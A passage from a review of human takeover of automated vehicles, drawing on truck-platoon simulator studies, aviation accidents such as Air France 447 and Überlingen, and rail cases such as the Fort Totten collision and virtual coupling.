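Frequent warnings could lose their effect. Experiments on collision warnings have found that people respond less after false alarms. However, Lees and Lee found in 2007 that drivers kept responding to unnecessary alarms if they could see the reason for them, such as a pedestrian who then decided not to cross. In a platoon, the automation would handle most slowdowns without help, and the reason for a warning may be harder to see because the driver's view might be only the back of a trailer. A screen showing the road ahead could therefore make the warnings more believable, even if it does not make drivers respond faster.

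### Keeping the driver busy

Another way to keep drivers ready is to automate only the speed and let them steer. *Driver behaviour and driver experience of partial and fully automated truck platooning* (Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund, 2017) compared this partial automation with full automation and ordinary cruise control. Twenty-four truck drivers spent 45 minutes with each system in a simulator. With both kinds of automation, they drove about 10 metres behind another truck at 82 km/h.

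On one questionnaire, drivers reported a significantly higher workload when steering behind the other truck with partial automation than when using full automation. They also made about eight more steering corrections per minute than with cruise control, and their position in the lane varied more. The researchers think the short view ahead may be the reason, because earlier work found that drivers steer less steadily when they can see 15 metres or less in front of them.

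Full automation raised the drivers' sleepiness by 1.4 points on a nine-point scale compared with cruise control. With partial automation, when the drivers steered themselves, sleepiness rose more slowly, but it still rose towards the end of the drive. A truck close ahead blocked the view in the automated drives but not in the cruise-control drive, so the blocked view may have contributed to the sleepiness as well as the automation.

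The drivers nevertheless rated their awareness of the situation higher with automation than with cruise control. Hjälmdahl and colleagues did not measure actual awareness, but they suspected that the drivers were overconfident, because other studies had found drivers of automated cars less prepared for unexpected events. Their experiment included no failures or emergencies, so it did not test whether the sleepier drivers would have taken over more slowly.

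These results are awkward for a platoon that relies on drivers in the following trucks. Steering gives those drivers more to do and they may tire of it, but they become sleepy sooner without it.

### A link failure while the leader brakes

The most direct test of an emergency takeover is an experiment from Linz, Austria, which Hager and colleagues published in May 2026. The link failed as the leader braked. The 50 participants sat on a moving platform and followed 10 metres behind an automated vehicle at 80 km/h. They could steer or brake at any time, to prevent a crash or because they felt too close.

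Each participant completed six runs, three with a display and three without. The display showed whether the vehicles were connected and gave the distance to the leader in metres. An alarm also sounded when the gap became too short. In each run the leader braked gently, moderately or hard at an unpredictable point, and the platoon lost its connection. The researchers analysed 293 of the 300 runs. In the table below, interventions are the average number of times a participant took control before the leader braked.

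| Leader's braking | Collisions with display | Collisions without display | Interventions with display | Interventions without display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 19 of 49 (39%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| 4 m/s² | 21 of 47 (45%) | 13 of 48 (27%) | 1.13 | 1.73 |
| 6 m/s² | 16 of 49 (33%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 1.06 | 1.74 |

Altogether, 88 of the 293 runs (30%) ended in a collision. As in the single-car experiments, participants could soon expect an emergency, so drivers on a real journey would probably do worse.

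Without the display, participants took control 80% more often before the leader braked (95% confidence interval 33% to 145%). Hager and colleagues regard the fewer interventions with the display as an improvement, because every unnecessary intervention can disturb the vehicles behind.

But the display may also have kept people in a dangerous position. Collisions were more common with it at every level of braking (39% overall, compared with 22% without it). After the researchers adjusted for the order of the runs and differences between participants, the odds of a collision without the display were 0.61 times those with it, but this difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.33 to 1.12). The display may therefore make no difference, or it may make collisions considerably more likely.

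The collision rates under hard and gentle braking suggest a possible explanation. A driver 10 metres behind a leader that brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared has to start braking within 0.9 seconds, even if their own car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Few people could take over that quickly. Yet hard braking led to a collision in only 25% of runs, slightly less often than gentle braking. Unless the leader braked only briefly, many participants had probably already dropped back or taken control. If the display reassured people, more of them would still have been close behind when the leader braked. An intervention that looks unnecessary during normal driving may then prevent a crash.

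The order of the runs had a significant effect on both collisions and interventions, and the researchers say it was linked to when each participant had the display. Some of the display's apparent effect could therefore come from practice, or from switching between driving with and without it.

The display also had no significant effect on how quickly participants braked. However, the analysis included only runs in which the follower was at least 2 seconds behind when the leader braked. At 80 km/h that is 44 metres, more than four times the platoon's gap, so the rule as the paper describes it excludes everyone who was still at the platoon distance. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a display speeds up an emergency takeover at that distance.

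Earlier experiments with platoon displays were more encouraging. Hager and colleagues cite a simulator study by Friedrichs and colleagues in which two visual displays increased truck drivers' trust and reduced crashes. The simulator had no motion or sound, which may have affected how urgent the situation felt. In other work that Hager and colleagues cite, drivers preferred information about their own vehicle and nearby traffic to information about the whole platoon. A display of that information suits the driver's immediate task but may not help the driver judge how an intervention will affect the trucks behind.

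### What a simulator can reproduce

Simulators let researchers repeat the same dangerous failure without hurting anyone. They are especially useful for comparing designs, such as a hand-held tablet and a mounted one, because many of the simulator's distortions affect both. Zhang cites several studies in which differences found in simulators also appeared on real roads. Exact times and crash rates are less reliable. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared handovers in a simulator with handovers on the road, but only in non-critical situations. A road test of a link failure 10 metres behind a braking truck would be too dangerous.

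Some of the distortions act in opposite directions. Participants respond faster when they expect something to happen, but they may accept a shorter gap or brake later because they know they cannot get hurt. The physical sensation is also incomplete. The Linz platform could accelerate at up to 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), so it could not fully reproduce braking at 6 m/s².

The experiments also study sleepiness and emergencies separately, though the two would occur together on a long journey. Hjälmdahl's drivers spent 45 minutes in the platoon and became sleepy, but nothing went wrong. Zhang's truck drivers faced an obstacle after only about five minutes and had been told to stay alert. Testing how a tired driver would cope would require a rare failure late in a long drive, and researchers could use each participant only once because the failure would no longer be a surprise.

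A larger omission is that the TNO and Linz experiments did not test how a participant's braking would affect a human driver behind them. Both used platoons of two vehicles, with one participant in the second. The Linz system can exchange data between several simulators, so researchers could put people in consecutive vehicles, make the first one brake, and record whether the next driver also takes over.

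## Evidence from aviation

Airline accident reports describe rare failures on long, uneventful flights, involving professional crews and real consequences. Simulator experiments seldom reproduce such failures. Since the 1990s, airliners have also carried collision-avoidance units that work much like V2V, exchanging data by radio and selecting compatible escape manoeuvres for the pilots to fly.

### The ironies of automation

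Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make its human operator more important. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which often includes the rare and difficult moments. The operator then has to handle those moments with less practice than before.

Bainbridge's main examples were industrial plants, but much of her argument carries over to truck platoons. Skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent a long time watching automation may perform like a beginner. In a platoon, the trucks behind would also have to absorb the oscillation.

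Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Some manual plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act within seconds of taking over has very little information to act on. Watching continuously does not solve this, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens.

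Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a truck's brakes were slowly weakening, its controller could apply them harder to keep the normal gap to the vehicle ahead, and the driver might notice nothing until an emergency stop. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, and de Waard and colleagues later reached the same conclusion after their platoon experiment. Bainbridge also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

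### Surprise and startle

An automation surprise is caused by a mismatch between what the operator expects and what the system does. This mismatch may exist for some time before the operator notices it. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) lists conditions under which surprises arise, taken from earlier work that includes Woods and Sarter's: the system acts without an immediate command, the operator doesn't fully understand the system, and the system gives little feedback about what it is doing or will do next.

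A common example is the mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. In some airliners, pilots use the same display to set either a descent angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. At 160 knots, an angle of 2.5 degrees means descending at about 700 feet per minute. In vertical-speed mode, a similar-looking entry means descending at 2,500 feet per minute.

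Aircraft systems can also change mode without a pilot's command. A truck similarly falls back from CACC to ordinary adaptive cruise control when it loses its radio link.

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, whose median experience was 7,500 flying hours, to find out how often automation surprises pilots in normal flying. They asked each pilot to recall the last time they had thought something like "What is it doing now?" and estimated that each pilot has about three surprises a year. For a pilot making the sample's median of 28 flights a month, that is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights.

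Few of the surprises were serious. About 90% did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, and only one of the 180 reported events damaged the aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimate that about once every three years a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

The pilots noticed 89% of the surprises themselves, while a colleague pointed out only 5%. But a survey cannot include surprises that nobody noticed, and people may remember their own discoveries best. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases. Because aircraft equipment is so reliable, De Boer and Dekker interpret these answers as a failure to understand the system. That is plausible, but the survey did not establish what had happened in each case.

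Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between new information and expectations, from startle, a physiological reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A loud takeover request can startle a driver who was expecting it, while a slowly shrinking gap can surprise a driver without startling them. A louder alarm might get the driver's attention sooner, but it would not help them understand why the gap is shrinking.

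### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, found that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode that lacks the normal protection against stalling.

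The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The one flying responded at once, saying "I have the controls". This was fast by the usual measure of takeover time. But within seconds he raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

The climb led to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilots needed to lower the nose.

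| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot applies full thrust but keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

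The original fault therefore lasted about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. BEA suggests several reasons. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning. The pilot may have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast, or that it could not stall. A guidance display also disappeared briefly, then came back and directed him to raise the nose.

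The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the speed readings became invalid again, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and set off the warning again.

The crew had less than the full four minutes to recover. BEA judged that about two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. Even so, two minutes is more than 40 times the average takeover time in driving experiments. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but the co-pilots did not connect the failure with the procedure for it.

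More time would help a platoon driver only if the driver could use it to understand the problem. A driver who does not know whether the radio, the radar or the brakes have failed may respond quickly and still make things worse. A takeover request should therefore identify what has failed and what is still working, as far as the system can tell.

### How two aircraft coordinate an escape

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. Each unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and tracks their distance and altitude. It recalculates the time until closest approach every second.

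According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, the German accident investigation authority, above about 20,000 feet the unit issues a traffic advisory once 48 seconds or less remain, telling the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the conflict persists at 35 seconds, the unit issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, their units exchange data so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The units give priority to manoeuvres that do not make the flight paths cross, so the higher aircraft normally climbs.

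The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. International training guidance at the time called for them to begin within 5 seconds and change their vertical speed at about a quarter of g. An aircraft in level flight then takes about 3 seconds to reach the usual target of 1,500 feet per minute. If both pilots did this with 36 seconds left, each aircraft would move about 740 feet, putting them nearly 1,500 feet (450 metres) apart.

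TCAS can also reverse its instructions if the first ones are not working. The version in use in 2002 could do so only if at least 9 seconds had passed since the first instruction and at least 4 seconds remained. The aircraft also had to be already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and the reversal had to give more separation than the original instructions. These conditions prevented frequent reversals, which could have made pilots stop trusting the system.

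### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying level at about 36,000 feet under air traffic control from Zurich.

One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. He was also dealing with a delayed Airbus, and the telephone lines he needed were not working. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict with less than a minute left and told the Tupolev to descend.

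| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Flying level | The controller begins telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend | TCAS instructs the crew to climb, just as they begin to descend |
| 29 | Descending | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster | Descending |
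| 13 | The crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear | Descending |
| 8 | Descending | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster |

A co-pilot in the Tupolev, who had no duties on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, because the aircraft did not automatically send them to the ground. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

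The TCAS plan would probably have worked even if the Tupolev had stayed level. The Boeing had started slightly lower. At the original target descent rate, it would have ended up about 700 feet below the Tupolev, but the Tupolev's descent removed that separation.

It also made the Boeing's next instruction harmful. According to the recorded altitudes, the Tupolev was slightly lower by the time TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster. The BFU found that the vertical distance between the aircraft shrank when the Boeing's crew obeyed. TCAS did not reverse its instructions because the conditions for a reversal were not met. The aircraft were descending at similar rates and within 100 feet of each other near the end.

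The Tupolev's crew had received contradictory rules. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but it also called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding a collision. International procedures left pilots free to use their own judgement. The crew had trained in the theory of TCAS but had not practised with it in a simulator, because the available simulators lacked it.

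The BFU concluded that a crew must follow a resolution advisory without delay. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews and operators, reports that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, currently requires pilots to follow the advisory unless doing so would put the aircraft in greater danger, such as hitting the ground or stalling.

### How often pilots follow the instructions

Pilots do not reliably follow resolution advisories, despite a clear rule to do so. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used European radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed, and 58% as not followed or flown in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, puts the opposite responses alone at 34%.

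Some of these pilots were probably slow rather than disobedient. Drozdowski and Michalski found much better compliance 12 seconds after the instruction, although almost a third of responses were still incorrect. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS issues an instruction to descend needs about 11 seconds to reach the target rate, even if its pilot responds as expected. BFU considered the Boeing crew's response at Überlingen correct, but according to the TCAS data, the aircraft was descending at less than 400 feet per minute 8 seconds after the instruction.

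Slow responses do not fully explain why pilots fail to follow instructions. FlightGlobal reports that pilots correctly followed instructions to climb or descend in no more than 30% of cases, however long the instruction lasted, and did the opposite in up to 22%. If the two crews in an encounter respond independently, one would comply while the other did the opposite in up to 13% of encounters. This is a rough upper estimate, since the crews may receive other kinds of instruction and their responses may be related.

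*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* could not show why pilots failed to comply, and says that this needs separate research. It also found that about 50 aircraft a day were flying with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only, so their crews would have received no instruction to climb or descend. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, add that some aircraft were flying with TCAS out of service.

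Gaps in training may partly explain this. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots train only about 30% of the time for instructions that make the flight paths cross. Among pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow TCAS, about 5% reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for 96.6% of a TCAS instruction's duration on average, but complied for the full duration in only 68% of runs. A training programme improved their compliance. Automating the response also increased the share of runs with full compliance, but it greatly reduced the time spent complying when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

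Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre through the autopilot or the guidance display. This could reduce slow or weak responses, but it would not resolve the conflict when a pilot believes the system's instruction is wrong.

### When a human overrides one linked vehicle

At Überlingen, the two TCAS units had selected manoeuvres that depended on each other, and a human decision in one aircraft invalidated the plan for both. The same could happen when linked road vehicles coordinate a manoeuvre. Suppose a truck in a platoon drops back to let a car merge. If the truck's driver mistakes the widening gap for a fault and accelerates, the truck may close the gap just as the car, still following the agreed plan, moves into it.

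Not every override has this effect. If the driver of a following truck brakes and the truck sends that command to the trucks behind, they can brake too. The danger is greatest when the driver's action conflicts with what the other vehicles have planned for.

The driver therefore needs to know what the other vehicles are about to do. The Tupolev's crew heard an instruction to climb, but they could not tell from it that the Boeing had been told to descend. In a platoon, the driver could learn enough from a short message such as "making room for a car", without a display of every truck.

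The other vehicles also need to know that a human has taken over. The Boeing's crew had to report their descent by voice, on a frequency that was busy at first, and the controller was occupied when they did. A truck could send a V2V message as soon as its driver touched the controls. The other vehicles would still have to check how the truck was moving, because the message could get lost. A later version of TCAS, 7.1, includes such a check and can reverse its instructions when one aircraft is not responding correctly.

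A ban on overriding the automation would be harder to justify on the road than in the air. BFU argued that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS does, but a driver may know more than the automation, for example after seeing a pedestrian that the truck's sensors have missed. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers across engineering tend to treat variation in human behaviour as a liability, although training, procedures and automation depend on people's ability to adapt. Linked vehicles should therefore stay safe when a driver overrides one of them, even if the driver is wrong to do so.

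### How far the comparison holds

Even trained pilots misread automation and disobey coordinated instructions, which is a bad sign for platoons that rely on ordinary drivers. But accident reports cover only the cases that ended badly. In the Dutch survey, pilots kept the aircraft out of an undesired state in nine out of ten automation surprises.

Drivers also have an easier task in some ways. An aircraft has to keep flying while its crew work out what is wrong, whereas a truck can usually slow down and stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop. For a truck, the equivalent is a minimal risk manoeuvre, though stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous.

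A larger crew does not always help. Three pilots failed to recognise the stall on Air France 447, and the Tupolev had five people in its cockpit. The Boeing's captain correctly began to descend while the co-pilot was away from his seat. A lone driver has no colleague to question a mistake, but a colleague's warning helps only if the person in control acts on it.

Aviation differs from platooning most in separation and time. When TCAS issued its instructions at Überlingen, the aircraft were about 13 kilometres apart and 36 seconds from collision. The 5 seconds allowed for a pilot to respond were about a seventh of that time. A platoon driver 10 metres behind a hard-braking truck has less than half a second in total, so coordinating vehicles by radio and then relying on drivers to carry out the manoeuvre could work only for hazards much further ahead.

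Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that engineers should not build a system if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

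## Evidence from rail

Bainbridge's advice to shut a process down automatically when something goes wrong suits railways well. A stopped train is normally safe, because the signalling system keeps other trains out of the section of track it occupies. Railways also coordinate traffic centrally, and one signaller in a control centre already oversees many trains. Railways have both kinds of link, since trains on a line share signalling equipment and one train's position limits how fast the next can go.

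Railways classify automation by grade. At grade 1 the driver drives, and a protection system can brake the train if the driver makes a dangerous mistake. At grade 2 the train controls its own speed while the driver stays in the cab, mainly to supervise. According to *GoA3+ Acceptance Project Completion* (2026) from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), grade 3 trains have no driver and grade 4 trains have no crew. If the automation on such a train cannot continue, a remote train operator may take over.

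### Signallers and automatic route setting

A signaller sets routes through junctions and decides which train goes first. Equipment called interlocking prevents the signaller from setting conflicting routes, so a poor decision usually causes a delay rather than a collision. On parts of the British network, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) performs most of these tasks, using the timetable and rules for late trains.

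In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared ARS with two simpler methods. Six experienced signallers from a large London signal box worked in a simulator of an area they knew. In one run they set every route by hand. In a second they could set up fixed paths that the system repeated for each train, and in a third ARS set the routes. Halfway through each 30-minute run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to send trains around it. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

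| Method | Workload, normal running | Workload, platform closed | Timetable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes set by hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Fixed paths | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| ARS | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Even with the platform closed, signallers using ARS reported less work than when they set routes by hand in normal running. But the closure more than doubled their workload, while with the other methods it rose by a third or less. The researchers suggest that the signallers had been less involved before the closure and suddenly had to catch up. The signallers also had to restrain the automation by placing electronic "reminders" that stop it from using a signal or a piece of track.

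The experiment had only six signallers, so its figures are imprecise, and two of the six scored better with fixed paths than with ARS. The researchers also chose a disruption that needed few phone calls and lasted only 15 minutes. Real disruptions involve more calls, and delays can build up for hours, so the increase in workload could be larger.

Automation can also add work for people elsewhere in the system. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a Dutch simulation in which automatic train operation increased the workload of traffic and network controllers. The information from the automated trains did not fit the controllers' existing software and procedures.

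Automatic Route Setting (ARS) does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. They rarely switch it off, and more often set a route before ARS can or disable it over one stretch of track. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched 21 signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes at a time, then asked how much they trusted the system. On average, the signallers spent 48% of their time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling. Individuals differed widely, even at the same desk with the same timetable.

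Signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how Automatic Route Setting (ARS) works and why it makes its decisions. In laboratory experiments, reliability had usually mattered most for trust. Understanding may have mattered more to signallers because ARS is already very reliable.

The evidence for this is moderate. The researchers compared high and low groups on 19 statements for each of three behaviours, so about three of the 57 comparisons would look significant by chance. Nine were significant, and three of those concerned understanding. The study also cannot show whether understanding leads people to intervene less or whether leaving the automation alone makes people feel they understand it. Either way, a signaller who cannot see the next route has to guess whether to step in, as a platoon driver would if the truck began to drop back without explanation.

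### The Fort Totten collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traces the accident to a fault in the equipment that detects trains.

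The Metro divided its track into sections, each with an electrical circuit. A transmitter at one end of the section sent a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. When a train entered the section, its wheels diverted the signal, and the system treated the section as occupied. It then sent speed commands to the train in the section and slowed or stopped the trains behind.

Five days before the accident, workers finished replacing a component of one circuit. The circuit's electronics then began producing a false signal that reached the receiver even when a train was present, so the section appeared empty. Almost every train that crossed it over the next five days went undetected. An undetected train received no speed commands and began to brake, but the trains before the accident had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again.

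Train 214 entered the faulty section at about 25 mph (40 km/h), although the system allowed 45 mph. Its operator was driving manually, against the rules, and had slowed because of a train ahead. Train 214 stopped entirely within the section. Train 112 was following in automatic mode.

| Time | What happened to train 112 |
|---|---|
| 4:56:41 pm | Its authorised speed drops from 55 mph (89 km/h) to zero |
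| About 4:57:03 | It stops |
| 4:57:20 | Its authorised speed returns to 55 mph, and it accelerates |
| About 4:58 | It hits train 214 at about 49 mph (79 km/h) |

None of this would have looked unusual to the operator of train 112. A passenger recalled her announcing that a train was ahead and they would soon be moving. When the train started again, she had good reason to think the track had cleared.

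The track curved to the right, and a fence restricted the view. Investigators repeated the approach with similar trains and found that part of train 214 would have been visible from 1,180 feet (360 metres), and its whole rear end from 470 feet (143 metres). If the operator had applied the emergency brake when the whole rear end came into view, her train would still have hit train 214 at about 24 mph (39 km/h). If she had braked three seconds later, it would have hit at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Investigators found the emergency brake applied but could not determine when she had applied it. The calculated impact speed of 49 mph suggests that she did so more than three seconds after the whole rear end came into view.

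The NTSB concluded that the operator did not have enough time to stop once the whole rear of train 214 was visible, but part of it was visible earlier. The NTSB's braking figures imply that her train needed roughly 175 metres to stop from 55 mph. If it was already travelling that fast when she first saw part of train 214, she could have avoided the collision by braking within about seven seconds.

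Most drivers in takeover experiments need less than seven seconds, but they usually receive a takeover request. This operator received none and had to realise that the train ahead was stationary and that her own train would not brake. A partly hidden train may also be harder to recognise. *Evaluating Train Drivers’ Performance to Inform the Development of Automatic Train Operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study of 43 train drivers, found that the size and contrast of an object on the track significantly affected how quickly drivers responded.

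The control centre could not have warned her. Its computers produced about 8,000 alarms a week for faulty track circuits, or one every 76 seconds, and the alarms cleared without any action by the controllers. About 3,000 of them were of the dangerous kind, in which an occupied section appeared empty. The automatic protection system also did not store where trains had been, so it could not detect that one had disappeared between two stations.

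In 2005, the Metro had two near-collisions that also followed a loss of train detection. Its engineers then developed a better test for the circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. The NTSB judged that the test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten.

The accident shows that stopping after a fault can be unsafe if the same fault hides the stopped vehicle. Train 214 correctly stopped when it lost its speed commands, but the fault also made the track appear clear to the train behind. A truck platoon could fail in a similar way if a truck stopped after a fault that also prevented it from reporting its position. The trucks behind should therefore treat a vehicle that disappears from the data as a hazard, and have their own sensors to check for it.

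### Drivers and remote operators who resume control

Rail researchers have studied fatigue and awareness more than takeover times. *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation* (Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann, 2017) reports that fatigue built up significantly among 26 train drivers in a two-hour simulator study. Grade 2 automation is a particular concern because the driver has little to do but must still respond quickly. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich cite eye-tracking research on drivers using the European Train Control System, which shows signalling information on a screen in the cab. These drivers watched the screen and only glanced at the track.

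The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) cites early results by Brandenburger that suggest operators at grades 3 and 4 have less fatigue, a more even workload and possibly faster reactions than at grade 2. That is plausible, because a remote operator can do other work between requests instead of watching one uneventful journey. However, the operator starts each takeover knowing almost nothing about the train.

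In *Situation Awareness in RTO*, Schackmann (2026) reports an online experiment with 160 people, 28 of them working train drivers. The experiment tested the effects of giving remote operators an additional task and of using takeover requests that direct their attention to the most critical part of the scene, an approach that had shown promise in cars. The train drivers tended to understand the situation better than the other participants, especially without the additional task, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation*, a summary of the experiment, notes that the drivers did not know the route, so some of their skills may not have helped. It advises designers to concentrate on helping operators understand what is happening in the first moments after a takeover request.

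An online experiment cannot reproduce a long shift, and other rail experiments have similar limits. *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train* tested takeovers during 20-minute drives. None of its participants were professional high-speed drivers, and they were told to stay focused. *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers* (Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues, 2025) studied fatigue directly, using 14 professional drivers in a grade 2 simulator to examine whether sensors on the body can reliably detect low vigilance.

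Remote driving also takes practice, even for professionals. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes a Dutch trial in which drivers from the national operator NS drove and parked a regional train from a control centre. They learned the basics quickly during training but, according to *Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (Europe's Rail, 2026), had trouble judging distances, staying aware of their surroundings and braking to stop at a target. A remote truck driver would face the same difficulties and also have to steer.

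Having staff on board can make it easier to control a train remotely. Naumann and Dreßler (2025) report that people could control a train with a tablet from the cab, the passenger compartment, the trackside or a control room. They judged this practicable, especially with staff still on the train.

### Virtual coupling

Conventional signalling keeps a train far enough back to stop before it reaches the current position of the train ahead. Virtual coupling would allow much shorter gaps because the follower would only have to stop behind the point where the leader will stop. The trains would exchange their positions, speeds and braking by radio. As with trucks that have unequal brakes, the gap has to cover the distance the follower travels before it brakes, plus the difference between the two trains' braking distances.

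Suppose two trains are travelling at 160 km/h. The leader brakes at 1.0 m/s², and the follower brakes at 0.9 m/s² after a 2-second delay. The table compares the gap under conventional signalling with the gaps under virtual coupling, including two cases in which a driver has to take over before the train brakes.

| Arrangement | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Full stopping distance | 1,190 m |
| Virtual coupling, automatic braking | 200 m |
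| Virtual coupling, driver adds 2.5 s | 310 m |
| Virtual coupling, driver adds 10 s | 640 m |

A safety analysis of the 200-metre gap has to assume that the train brakes automatically, because every second of driver delay adds 44 metres to the gap needed. However, a railway could allow 10 seconds for a takeover and still run trains at little more than half the conventional distance apart. In truck platoons, by contrast, the gap needed for even an average takeover removes most of the benefit of driving close together.

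The shorter gap also gives less protection if the leading train derails or hits an obstacle, because it may then stop much faster than its brakes could stop it. In the extreme case where it stops instantly, a train following 200 metres behind would hit it at about 150 km/h. A gap of the full stopping distance protects against this, but a driver who reacted faster would make almost no difference.

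Losing the radio link also leaves the follower too close for a while. If the leader continues at 160 km/h and the follower immediately brakes at 0.9 metres per second squared, the follower needs about 21 seconds to regain its full stopping distance, and slows to about 90 km/h in that time. The automation has to start braking at once. A driver could take over afterwards, when the gap is safe. The TNO researchers chose the same order for their virtual tow bar.

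### What carries over to the road

In *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (2020), Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues at Delft University of Technology reviewed research on automation in road, air, sea and rail transport. They considered a finding transferable between modes if studies in at least two modes agreed, or if researchers had studied it widely in one mode and the differences between modes seemed unlikely to matter.

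By this test, relying too much on automation is dangerous everywhere, particularly when operators do not understand how it works. Training also helps everywhere, especially when it includes automation failures. The review draws more tentative conclusions about how long people need to understand a situation, because a ship's crew usually has much more time than a car driver. Lessons about teamwork do not apply to a driver who works alone.

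Train and car drivers both work alone and have little time, which makes rail a closer comparison than aviation in those respects. But train drivers have far more training, and a busy road has many more vehicles close together. Only three of the 74 studies in the review concerned rail, and none dealt solely with the transition from automatic to manual control. The review also left out research on traffic controllers, so it did not cover signallers, whose work is the closest rail equivalent to supervising a robotaxi fleet.

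Papadimitriou and colleagues list differences between the modes that include reaction time, team size, traffic and training, but not the consequences of stopping, which may matter most for a connected fleet. A signaller can usually leave a stopped train where it is while dealing with another, because the signalling protects the stopped train and nobody else needs that track immediately. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane has no such protection and may block an ambulance. Its operator therefore has less freedom to let it wait, so the comparison with signallers probably makes supervising a fleet of cars look easier than it is.

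## Models and experiments on one person supervising many vehicles

A robotaxi company saves on wages only if each remote operator can supervise many cars. Researchers have estimated how many by modelling the operator's time, applying queueing theory and putting people in simulated control rooms. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports that existing estimates range from two to 12 vehicles per person, and attributes the disagreement largely to differences in the length and complexity of the operators' interventions.

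### Fan-out

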